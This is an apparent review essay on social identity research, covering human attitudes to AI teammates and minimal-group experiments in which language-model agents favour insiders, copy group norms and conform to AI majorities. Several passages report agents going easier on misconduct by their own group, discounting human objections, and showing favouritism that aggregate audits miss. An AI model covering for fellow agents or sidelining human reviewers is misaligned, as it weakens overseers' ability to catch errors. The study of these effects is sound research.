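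Feeling close to a robot can also weaken a team. DBusiness' *U-M Study* describes an experiment in which 44 teams, each with two people and two robots, competed at moving bottles. When people connected more with their robots, subgroups formed within the team, and teamwork and performance declined. In Gaertner and Dovidio's model, this would be a new group boundary within the team. If an office gives each employee a personal AI assistant, the employees may grow attached to their own assistants and less attached to one another.

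### Agents that give to the other group

Artificial agents can also affect the boundary between groups of people. Igwe and Durrheim (2024) put simple programs into a game between minimal groups of South African students in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*. Eight players formed two groups of four, supposedly based on how they had estimated the number of dots. In every round, each player gave one token to a player of their choice, and everyone could see who had given to whom.

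The first experiment had 400 players: 280 students and 120 programs that always gave to a random member of the other group. Students with more programs in the other group favoured their own group less than students with more programs in their own group. Students did not follow the example of the programs in their own group. They gave these programs less than they gave their human groupmates, and rated them as less fair (3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.48). Igwe and Durrheim think the students saw the programs as breaking the norm of loyalty. They also conclude that the programs strengthened favouritism among their groupmates, but every game in this experiment included programs, so there was no game without them for comparison.

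The second experiment had 480 players (360 people and 120 programs) and, unlike the first, included games without programs. The programs now used a machine learning model to predict which outsiders would return a token, and gave to one of them. About 30 per cent of the time they found none and gave to their own group instead. In games with programs, favouritism was lower than in all-human games and declined over the 15 rounds. Where only one group contained programs, the reduction came mainly from the other group, whose members had received the programs' gifts. People no longer gave less to programs in their own group than to human groupmates, but they still didn't imitate the programs.

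Igwe and Durrheim conclude that an agent needs a good reputation in its own group to weaken favouritism. That is plausible, but unlike the old programs, the new ones both gave some tokens to their own group and chose outsiders who were likely to give back. The second change could explain the improvement even if reputation had no effect. In both experiments, people responded to gifts but not to examples, which fits Yamagishi's reciprocity account.

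The students believed that all the players were human, and in the second experiment they rated the programs as more human than the people. The results therefore show how students respond to generous outsiders, and may not hold for players known to be AI. Students who knew that a program had given them a token might feel no obligation to return it, just as many of Karpus and colleagues' American participants felt little guilt about exploiting a cooperative AI. An online community that used such agents to reduce hostility might then have to deceive its members or lose the effect.

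### Learning who is a bot

Contact research normally concerns people who know they are dealing with an outsider. In *Getting in touch*, Wullenkord, Fraune and colleagues (2016) applied this approach to robots by comparing actual contact with imagined contact, in which people only picture a meeting. They were also interested in touch, because people who feel uneasy about robots might react worse when they have to touch one, as an elderly person with a robot assistant would have to.

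Savela and colleagues' surveys provide a rough test of whether people who have had contact with robots are more accepting of them. In the second sample, people who had used or interacted with a robot identified slightly more with teams that included robots, but the first sample showed no such link. The link may arise because people who like robots seek them out, just as people who like another human group may seek out its members.

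In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning people to interact repeatedly with bots, in three experiments with 975 participants. A conference paper by the same team, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, gives details of two experiments with 675 people.

In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Points given away tripled, and the candidate had already decided how many of the 30 to return. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the replies. The same three players never met twice, so selectors could learn about candidates in general but could not build a relationship with one. When bots took part, they made up half of the candidates and ran on GPT-4o, a language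 model that OpenAI released in 2024.

The bots returned about 19 points and human candidates about 11. In the first experiment, participants did not know there were any bots, and selectors chose bots and humans about equally often. They could have told the two apart by message length, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for humans, but they came to expect about 14 points from either. By the last round the humans were returning fewer than 10, so they were benefiting from a reputation the bots had earned.

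In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in one condition an icon identified each candidate as human or bot. Selectors who saw the icons and invested their points chose the human 59 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, but 42 per cent of the time in the last five. Selectors who saw no icons showed no preference. By the final round, selectors who saw the icons expected about 18 points from bots and 13 from humans. The early preference for humans and the later one for bots were each only just statistically significant, but Jiang and colleagues report the same pattern in the longer paper.

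The icon at first made selectors less likely to choose bots because it let them act on their distrust. Later it made them more likely to choose bots, because they knew which partners were bots and so good experiences with those partners could improve their opinion of bots. Since each bot was a new partner, the selectors also had to generalise from one bot to the next.

But selectors learned that bots paid better, which is different from counting them as "us". They would presumably have learned just as quickly to avoid bots that paid poorly. The roles also differed from those in Karpus and colleagues' Trust game, where the second player could profit by betraying an AI, while Jiang's selectors depended on how much the bot gave them. Someone might be happy to rely on a machine to treat them fairly and still treat it unfairly when the roles are reversed.

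An AI label may also do lasting harm in some settings. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled AI made a shrinking share of their two-player deals with partners labelled human as the rounds went on (p = 0.020), while players labelled human showed no trend. The two trends did not differ significantly (p = 0.090), so this is only a hint that bargainers gradually exclude players labelled AI.

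### Closeness and the label "human"

Conversation helped people cooperate with GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's games, but probably not by making them feel closer to it. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the effect to coordination, saying that the AI stated a cooperative plan and kept to it, so further chats could add little.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured closeness directly. They had 492 university students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner by text, following a procedure that psychologists designed to help strangers bond. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by students in a laboratory and others by PaLM 2, a Google language model that the researchers had asked in February 2024 to play six invented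 students.

When participants believed that their partner was human and the questions were personal, the AI's answers created more closeness than the human answers. Kleinert and colleagues had expected the opposite. The AI revealed more about its characters than the students revealed about themselves, which the researchers think explains its advantage. Telling participants that the partner was an AI reduced closeness but did not eliminate it. Participants also wrote shorter answers when they were told this, which suggests that they were less motivated to take part.

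This partly supports prediction 3, that people respond to an AI's social cues whatever they believe about its mind. Participants still came to feel closer to a partner they believed was an AI, but that belief weakened the response. The comparison between AI and human answers is less reliable, because the human answers came from only six students, who were told to answer each question within 90 seconds. A partner labelled as an AI also introduced itself with a name, an age and a field of study, which may have put off some participants because it looked like a lie.

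Participants felt closest to the AI when they wrongly believed it was human, so a company that wants users to feel attached has a reason to hide that they are talking to an AI. In Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human*, Bastian Schiller, one of the researchers, warns that emotional closeness could be used to deliberately manipulate people. Hiding this would also prevent any change in attitudes to AI as a group, since users would think the warmth came from people.

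### Ordinary use and Allport's conditions

Everyday use of an AI assistant only partly meets Allport's conditions. Cooperation is the easiest to find, as when a user and an assistant revise a document together. They also share a goal in a sense, though the assistant pursues it because developers trained it to. The company that sells the assistant may have other goals, such as keeping the user subscribed.

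Equal status is more doubtful. The user gives orders and can end the conversation, but the assistant may know far more about the subject. A user may therefore treat it as a servant in one exchange and an expert in the next, but never as an equal. Support from authorities also varies. An employer may require staff to use the same assistant that a school forbids.

Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact can reduce prejudice even without Allport's conditions, so it might still improve attitudes to AI. But their estimates come from contact between people, and there is no good reason to expect effects of the same size from contact with AI.

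Even when contact improves attitudes towards the people involved, the improvement may not extend to the rest of their group. In a field experiment that Salma Mousa published in 2020, Iraqi Christians who played in football teams with Muslims became friendlier towards Muslims in their league, but changed little in how they behaved towards Muslim strangers. Similarly, someone who likes a writing assistant may not become more favourable towards the system that rejected their loan application, even if both count as AI. Generalising was easier for Jiang's selectors because all their bots ran on one model and behaved alike. It is quite reasonable to generalise between products that run on the same model, and experience with one is better evidence about the other than meeting one person is about a nation.

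### AI as a group apart

Older surveys mostly measured fears about work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* reports that 85 per cent of Americans in a 2017 Pew Research survey favoured limiting robots to hazardous jobs. It also describes how Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel used the Eurobarometer, a regular European opinion survey, to study growing wariness of AI at work, particularly among blue-collar workers. These attitudes fit the idea of a realistic threat. But the Pew survey came years before chatbots were widely used, and people can want to protect jobs from machines without seeing machines as a rival group.

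*Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* tests identity threat more directly, as one of many possible predictors of how much people care about the interests of AI systems. The strongest predictors were "substratism" (prejudice against beings because of the material they are made of), being a science fiction fan, believing that technology can have a spirit, and positive emotions towards AI. Neither realistic threat nor identity threat was among them. This counts somewhat against prediction 4, that capable and humanlike machines will seem more like outsiders because they threaten people. It suggests some people exclude AI because of what it is made of, whether or not they fear it. However, a person could have moral concern for an AI system without trusting it, or the reverse.

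*A race to belief* (2025) found that participants tended to prefer an AI adviser for factual questions and a human adviser for social ones. It analysed these choices with a model in which evidence builds up until a person chooses one option. The model's starting point measures any leaning before the evidence comes in, and its drift rate measures how fast and in which direction the evidence then moves the person. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 means no leaning. Participants therefore seem to have judged which adviser suited the question. If they had seen AI as a disliked outgroup, one would expect them to start out leaning towards the human.

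Some people may also turn to AI because they distrust other people, as *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes. For instance, someone who expects colleagues to gossip might confide in a chatbot. If so, a person may rely heavily on AI because they feel let down by their own group, without counting AI as part of it.

### When acceptance becomes over-trust

Research on prejudice usually treats shared identity and contact as beneficial, because treating people more warmly is a gain in itself. But greater acceptance of an AI adviser is useful only if the advice is good enough. *A race to belief* warns that people may defer to AI without enough scrutiny on factual questions, which are the ones where its participants preferred AI.

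To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. A wary user accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes 72 right and 4 wrong. After a month on the same "team" as the assistant, the user accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes 85.5 right and 8 wrong. The user now accepts 13.5 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is less than about 3.4 times the benefit of accepting a right one, which may be true for restaurant recommendations but hardly for drug doses.

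To find out whether a shared identity harms oversight, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept an AI's right answers and its wrong ones. A trust questionnaire would show only that users had become more trusting. In both the desert task and Steain and colleagues' shell game, students gave weight to a machine teammate's advice regardless of its quality, which is reason for concern.

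Jiang and colleagues' results are more reassuring, because selectors who saw the icons became more accurate about the bots and, even in the final round, expected slightly less from them than they returned. But at the end of every round, those selectors saw what their partner had returned. Contact can correct over-trust only where people find out about mistakes. A user who asks an assistant to summarise a contract may not discover a missing clause for years, if at all, and a long run of apparently good answers will increase trust even if some of them are wrong.

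Gaertner and Dovidio's dual identity, in which people keep their old group within the new one, may suit this kind of work better than a single common identity. A hospital could give doctors and a diagnostic system a shared target for patient outcomes while clearly labelling the system's suggestions and making a named doctor responsible for checking them. The shared target would encourage cooperation, and the doctor would still have a reason to disagree. To test this, an experimenter could plant errors in the system's suggestions and compare how many this team catches with how many a team catches when it has the shared target but no separate checking role.

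## Minimal-group experiments on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models pick up group bias from their training text, and whether they act on it when a prompt puts them in a group.

### Sentences that begin with "We are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

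Fifty-six of the models completed sentences given only the opening words "We are" or "They are". All but four wrote positive sentences more often after "We are", and all but six wrote negative ones more often after "They are". On average, "We are" raised the odds of a positive sentence by 93 per cent, and "They are" raised the odds of a negative one by 115 per cent. For example, if 40 per cent of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 56 per cent of its "We are" sentences would be. In web text of the kind used to train the models, the corresponding increases were 68 and 70 per cent, and most models did not differ significantly from that text.

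The researchers trained some of the older models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The two figures for these models rose from 86 to 361 per cent and from 83 to 550 per cent. They then repeated the training on one small model, GPT-2, after deleting the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they" from the posts. This model ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less. The result supports the view, which Wang and colleagues also hold, that models learn the bias from text.

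Models trained further on people's preferences, as most commercial assistants are, showed less of both biases. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports that in Chinese, instruction tuning also often narrowed the gap in sentiment between ingroup and outgroup sentences, but gaps in toxicity were more persistent. In records of real conversations, Hu and colleagues found that chatbots still wrote more positively after "We are" and more negatively after "They are". Users were considerably more negative about "them" than the chatbots were.

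However, nothing in these prompts assigned the model to a group. "We are" often begins a company's description of itself, and "They are" often begins a complaint. One GPT-2 completion described a group of talented young people "making it to the next level". A model could produce the whole pattern by learning what usually follows these words, without being inclined to treat anyone differently. To test for that inclination, researchers have to give the model resources to divide.

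### Agents as schoolchildren

Wang and colleagues gave a version of Tajfel's task to 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the best. They split the agents at random into Group A and Group B. In each trial, an agent picked one of 13 columns to divide points between two others. This is their "equal-penalty" matrix, in which each point gained by one recipient costs the other a point:

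| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingroup member gets | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Outgroup member gets | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

Column 7 is the fair choice, giving each recipient 12 points. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was close to 7, at 6.84 for two insiders and 6.88 for two outsiders. When one recipient came from each group, the average fell to 4.17. Column 4 gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9.

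The total is 24 in every column but the last, so this matrix can't show whether agents would accept a smaller total to favour their group. A second matrix can, because favouring the insider takes about twice as many points from the outsider as it gives the insider. Column 7 gives both recipients nothing. The average choice was 4.67, where the insider gets about 5 points and the outsider loses about 6. Like many of Tajfel's boys, the agents did not choose the option with the highest total.

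Swapping the two rows moved the agents' choices to the other end of the matrix, so the agents weren't simply picking low column numbers. They wrote notes to themselves after each trial, and their favouritism grew over the trials.

In another version, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice between an insider and an outsider was 6.72, compared with 6.91 when both recipients came from the same group. This difference was not statistically significant, and the bias vanished on the other matrices too. It returned when the researchers led agents to doubt that the others were human.

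These results fit prediction 7, that a model's favouritism will shrink or vanish when the outsiders are people. But the results are hard to interpret because the researchers gave each agent the profile of a boarding-school pupil, with a name, age, interests and personality traits. GPT-4o-mini was therefore playing a human child, in a scene much like Tajfel's original experiment with boys from one school. One agent explained that it had chosen column 1 to reward "my classmate in Group A". It may have been continuing a school story, or reproducing a result that textbooks describe.

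The school setting also complicates the comparison with humans. Telling a "pupil" that the other group is human implies that the pupil is not, which makes the story about two groups of schoolchildren an odd one. The bias may have vanished because the model learned to treat people well, or because the new scene no longer suggested rivalry. A cleaner test would leave out the school, describe the allocator as an AI, and vary only whether the outsider is a person.

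The prompt also told each agent that its own outcome depended on how others allocated points to it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of group identity from that of expected favours. The same was true of Tajfel's experiments with boys. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) moves further from Tajfel's design by replacing arbitrary labels with similarity between the characters that agents play, which gives an agent a reason besides membership to prefer one source over another.

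### Five hundred turns between Kappa and Tilon

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) studied repeated interactions between agents. Each simulation had 20 agents, half labelled "Kappa" and half "Tilon". On each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip about someone else, criticise the partner or offer an alliance.

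Every agent had a trust score for every other agent, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed rules updated the scores after each action. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15 and cooperation raised it by 0.20, while a neutral response changed nothing. Each agent's prompt included its current scores.

Lee measured how differently agents treated the two groups with a quantity called action homophily:

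action homophily = (average change in trust after an action towards an insider) − (average change after an action towards an outsider)

For example, if agents compliment 90 per cent of insiders and 80 per cent of outsiders and are otherwise neutral, action homophily is 0.15 × 0.9 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.015.

Lee tested six openly available models that are small by current standards, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model went through 20 simulations in each of three conditions, 360 in all. The partner's label was hidden in one condition, visible in another, and visible with cooperation scarce in the third. A further condition showed the labels less often. The table gives action homophily with visible labels, and the final trust gap, which is how much more agents trusted insiders than outsiders on average.

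| Model | Action homophily | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, labels shown less often | Trust gap, scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

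When labels were hidden, the gap was within 0.008 of zero for every model. Lee takes this as support for the theory of salience, but agents that could not see a partner's label had no way to favour their own group. The theory is about distinctions that people know of but disregard in some situations, and this condition did not test such a distinction.

The main version of Lee's experiment repeated the group labels up to 21 times per turn, because they also appeared in the list of trust scores. When Lee removed them from the list and showed only the agent's own label and its partner's, the models still showed between 34 and 80 per cent of the original bias. Two mentions were therefore enough to produce favouritism, and further mentions usually increased it. Human experiments have likewise found that bias grows with the salience of the group.

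Scarcity did not increase the bias, contrary to Sherif's theory of competition. Under scarcity, each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. The average trust gap shrank for all six models. Pairs with high mutual trust became more concentrated within groups for Falcon, but less so for Qwen3. This is a weak test of Sherif's theory because each agent had its own budget and the groups had no prize to compete for.

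Before the main study, Lee ran the simulations with a prompt saying that group cohesion could bring advantages and that competition between groups mattered. Lee reasoned that if agents favoured insiders only because they took the labels as an implied instruction, this prompt should have produced a stronger effect than the neutral one in the main study. For four of the six models, it produced a weaker effect relative to the variation between runs. But three of those four complimented their partners on 98 or 99 per cent of turns under the earlier prompt, which left almost no room for a difference between insiders and outsiders. The result therefore doesn't rule out that agents took the labels as an implied instruction.

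The agents' stated reasons suggest that some agents read a conflict into the scene. When labels were visible, between 7 and 31 per cent of the reasons mentioned Kappa or Tilon, depending on the model. Qwen3's stated reason for a neutral response was that the two agents were "from rival groups", though the standard prompt mentioned no rivalry. Role-play explains this reason at least as well as loyalty does.

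### How small differences add up

The final trust gaps depend on Lee's rules as well as the models. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times. Llama agents complimented roughly 91 per cent of insiders and 79 per cent of outsiders. At those rates, each meeting would add 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.018 more trust within a group than across groups, and 2.6 meetings would add about 0.047. Llama's actual gap was 0.033, perhaps because trust could not rise above 1.

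Lee also describes a feedback loop, in which agents see that they trust insiders more and so treat them even better. The final trust gaps are not evidence of this loop. Every model's gap is smaller than its action homophily multiplied by 2.6, so simple addition is enough to explain it. The loop may still exist, and it could have raised the action homophily itself. Lee's rule of thumb that each percentage point of difference in compliments produces a trust gap of about 0.012 seems much too high. Under scarcity, Llama's difference was 5.3 points, so by this rule its trust gap should have been 0.064, but it was 0.009.

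However, the gaps were still growing after 500 turns, and they could grow faster in real use. The simulation paired agents at random, but agents in real use may choose whom to work with. An agent that starts with a slight preference for insiders could then meet fewer outsiders and have fewer chances to learn that they are reliable.

In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) mathematically studied the feedback between trust and opinion. In their simulations, 100 simple learning agents exchanged opinions on yes-or-no issues and tracked how much they trusted each other. Agreement built trust, and agents moved away from the opinions of speakers they distrusted. The researchers gave every agent an arbitrary label, A or B, then made some agents overestimate their agreement with messages from their own group and underestimate their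 agreement with messages from the other group.

The outcome depended on how strong this bias was and how many agents had it. In some simulations, agents split into two camps unrelated to their labels. In others, trust and opinions both divided along the labels, or trust did so regardless of the agents' opinions. Testing agents one at a time can therefore reveal a bias but not its effect on a population. The simulated agents were equations, although in separate tests a language model changed its opinions in the predicted direction 95 per cent of the time and its trust 86 per cent of the time. The simulations show what could happen among language-model agents, but don't establish that it does.

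### Audits that count actions but not recipients

Someone checking the logs of Lee's agents could easily have missed the bias. No model criticised or gossiped more when labels became visible. Llama complimented its partners on about 85 per cent of turns whether or not it could see their labels, and no action's share of its turns changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The overall rate would be 85 per cent whether Llama complimented both groups equally or complimented insiders 91 per cent of the time and outsiders 79 per cent.

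Lee prints two consecutive turns in which a Kappa agent met a Tilon agent and then another Kappa agent. Its trust in each was 0.50, but it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the other Kappa agent. Neither response would look suspicious on its own, because a neutral greeting isn't hostile.

Lee calls this discrimination invisible to standard audits, but an auditor could have found it in the logs by sorting actions by the recipient's group before counting them. The same check would apply to oversight. If an AI reviewer approves 95 per cent of all the code it sees, its overseers should also compare its approval rates for code by its own model and code by others. Favouritism is harder to check for when the groups have no labels, because the auditor has to guess which recipients to compare.

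### When generosity costs the agent something

In Wang and colleagues' task, an agent gave up nothing by being generous. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when being generous means giving up points, using fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds, and on each turn an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the group labels and with or without a record of the earlier rounds. In one version of these decisions, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep some.

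Chen measured the label effect as the insider's lead over the outsider, in points, when the labels were visible, minus that lead when they were hidden. In the free version, twelve of the OpenAI models showed an effect above 3 points, with a median of about 6. Their median fell to about 2 in the costly version. Chen concludes that the effect in earlier studies was large mostly because giving was free.

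That conclusion goes somewhat too far. Points that an agent keeps cannot go to either group, so the label effect would shrink even if the agent divided the rest as unequally as before. The bias falls much less when measured as the insider's share of the points given away. In one test where agents could keep points, they kept about 4 and the label effect was about 2.6, so the insider got roughly 4.3 points and the outsider 1.7. The insider's share was therefore about 72 per cent. In the version where agents could not keep points, an effect of 6 means 8 points for the insider and 2 for the outsider, a share of 80 per cent.

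The version in which participants lose nothing by favouring their own group is also closer to Tajfel's experiment, in which boys divided money that they could not keep. Such favours are common in practice. For example, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents, or decides whose report to read first, may lose nothing by preferring its own group.

### Copying what the group does

The record of earlier rounds often mattered more than the label. In the costly version, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. The effect extended to strangers with the same label who had not taken part in those rounds. To find out why, Chen replaced the real records with invented ones in which each group had favoured itself, everyone had divided the points equally, or the agent's own group had favoured the other group.

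The table gives results for selected models, in points out of ten. The label effects come from decisions made without any record, and the last two columns show the insider's lead after an invented record. A negative number means the agent favoured the outsider.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | Own group had favoured itself | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
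| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 8.23 | −8.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

After a record of equal splits, every model showed favouritism of between 0 and 1.6 points. Agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when it had favoured outsiders. Social identity theory does not predict that agents would favour the other group, and a model merely reciting the textbook result of Tajfel's experiments would not do so either. The copying somewhat resembles Yamagishi's suggestion that people favour their own group partly because everyone else does.

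An individual's behaviour could matter more than their group's. Chen had some agents choose between an insider who had been stingy to them and an outsider who had been generous. With the labels hidden, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured the insider. The stronger models' choices resemble what Kurzban and colleagues expect of people, because they think people care about group markers mainly as clues to who will support them.

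When Chen hid the labels but kept the agents' names, the agents still favoured their own group, because the record showed which group each name belonged to. When Chen also changed the names, this favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. Lee's agents showed no bias when labels were hidden. Chen is therefore wrong to present this result as a correction to Lee, who Chen says mistook the recognition of individuals for a lasting group bias.

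Chen also found that agents reported feeling less attached to their group after two of its members had repeatedly mistreated them. A public reprimand from the other members restored this attachment better than an apology or repayment did. On o3 and several older or smaller models, agents treated a cheat from their own group more leniently than one from the other group, by 1 to 4.3 points. This is the opposite of the black sheep effect and could be a problem if agents had to report each other's misconduct.

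### The newest models

The three most recent models in Chen's study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed no label effect in the free task. Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions in societies that had formed without an invented record. At least for current leading models, these results count against prediction 6, that a model will favour recipients who share its label.

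Some slightly older models also fit the prediction poorly, but because they showed too much bias rather than too little. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to the insider in the free version, far exceeding the roughly human bias predicted. Bias also did not decline steadily as models improved. It was near its maximum in GPT-5.6 Terra and absent in GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody knows why the newest models differ. Their developers may have trained them to be fairer. The models may also recognise Tajfel's experiment, which could as easily lead them to avoid its famous result as to reproduce it. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 stopped being fair when they saw an invented record in which each group favoured itself, and they then favoured insiders by more than 5 points. Astra had been fair in live games partly because every agent ran on the same model and began with an equal split, which the others could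 copy. It might well favour its own group in a system where other agents already did so. Opus 5.5 was the exception, since it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. In one test, more than half of decisions gave one recipient all ten points when the prompt included the reminder "you receive nothing either way", but a quarter did when the reminder was removed. Replacing "group" with "team" raised the label effect to its maximum on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Neither change altered the labels or payoffs, so both results support prediction 8, that a model's choices will follow what the scene suggests. The effect of the record was more stable on the stronger models, but rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed it on GPT-4.1 mini.

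Chen's agents interacted only with other agents, so the study doesn't show whether current models would treat people as outsiders. It also included only three Claude models, and not the most capable one.

### Labels in teams with a shared task

Agents in real systems usually work together, and an arbitrary label could interfere. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents into teams drawn from up to five families of small open models, such as Qwen and Gemma. In one game the agents had to elect a leader, and in another they had to agree on members to remove. Each team succeeded or failed as a whole, and the instructions offered no reward for supporting an agent of the same family.

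In each round, an agent voted and sent a message to two others. The researchers looked for clusters of agents that followed each other's votes, and scored how well these clusters matched the model families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The score was between 0.02 and 0.08 when agents could not see each other's family. When they could, it was between 0.24 and 0.53 in the election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game.

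The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might be labelled Gemma. The clusters mostly followed the false labels instead of the real families. Clusters also formed when the labels were colours, so the family names' reputations cannot explain the effect. This setup is closer to a true minimal group than the schoolchildren experiment, because the agents did not play characters or hand out points.

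Visible labels also made the teams worse at their tasks. On average, they needed 30 per cent more rounds and produced 55 per cent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. In a version where the elected leader answered a difficult science question for the team, labelled teams were right about a tenth less often.

The agents' choices could reflect coordination rather than favouritism. When agents must agree on a leader and there is no obvious candidate, a label gives them a way to narrow the choice. If each Qwen agent expects the others to back a Qwen candidate, backing one is a sensible first step, even though the team then gets stuck between several candidates. The researchers did find that agents used more coordination language when the labels were false. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by labelling one agent as the obvious candidate. Agents that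 only wanted to coordinate should then support it whatever its family.

The remedy may be the same either way. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest hiding family labels from the agents while the software that manages them keeps a record, so that people can still trace each action to a model. This is easy to test, but it may not suit teams that include people. GPT-4o-mini stopped favouring insiders when told that the outsiders were human. If other models do the same, hiding who is human would remove the cue that protects people from the bias.

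## How language models treat answers and partners labelled AI or human

Agents in working systems seldom hand out points. More often, they decide whether to accept an answer from another agent or a person, and this decision directly affects oversight. If a model gives an objection less weight because a human raised it, human reviewers lose influence even though no one has removed them.

### Seven peers who agree on a wrong answer

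Conformity means giving up one's own answer for the majority's. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. His participants repeated the actors' answer about 32 per cent of the time. In 1990 Dominic Abrams and colleagues tested how group membership affects conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that people in that study conformed 58 per cent of the time when the majority came from their own group and 8 per cent when it came from another, compared with 32 per cent in a neutral setting.

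Soffer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 12 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's lines, drawn as rows of equals signs. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked each of these questions again in a new conversation, below scripted answers from seven "previous participants" who all picked the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of questions on which the model switched to that wrong option.

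The researchers divided the participants in three ways. In one prompt, they assigned the model to Group Blue and said that the others belonged to Blue or Green. In another, they told the model, truthfully, that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were AI assistants like it and others were human. In the third, the groups were the model's own family and OpenAI's GPT models. A label beside each answer showed the participant's group.

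Without any labels, the models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time. The table gives the rates with labels. In the last two columns, one of the seven participants dissents by giving the correct answer.

| Groups | Ingroup majority | Outgroup majority | Ingroup majority, outgroup dissenter | Outgroup majority, ingroup dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 22.5% | 2.2% |
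| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 21.6% | 3.2% |

Labelling peers as AI raised conformity above the unlabelled rate, while labelling them as human had no detectable effect. In a direct comparison, models followed a wrong AI majority 5.6 percentage points more often than a wrong human one (interval 3.4 to 7.8). The rise for a majority from the model's own family was not statistically significant. This was due to one small Llama model, which conformed 41 per cent of the time without labels and less under every label. Without that model, all three ingroup effects are significant.

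Soffer and colleagues found a much smaller ingroup effect in models than in humans. An ingroup majority raised the models' conformity by roughly a quarter to a third, compared with about 80 per cent for people. But the colour labels produced an outgroup effect nearly as large, in relative terms, as the human one. A Green majority cut the models' conformity by 68 per cent, while an outgroup cut people's by 75 per cent. The ingroup effect may be larger in people partly because Abrams's participants answered in public, where agreeing with one's own group can win approval. The models had no approval to gain, but they could still treat an outsider's answer as poor evidence.

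### How a correct ally backfires

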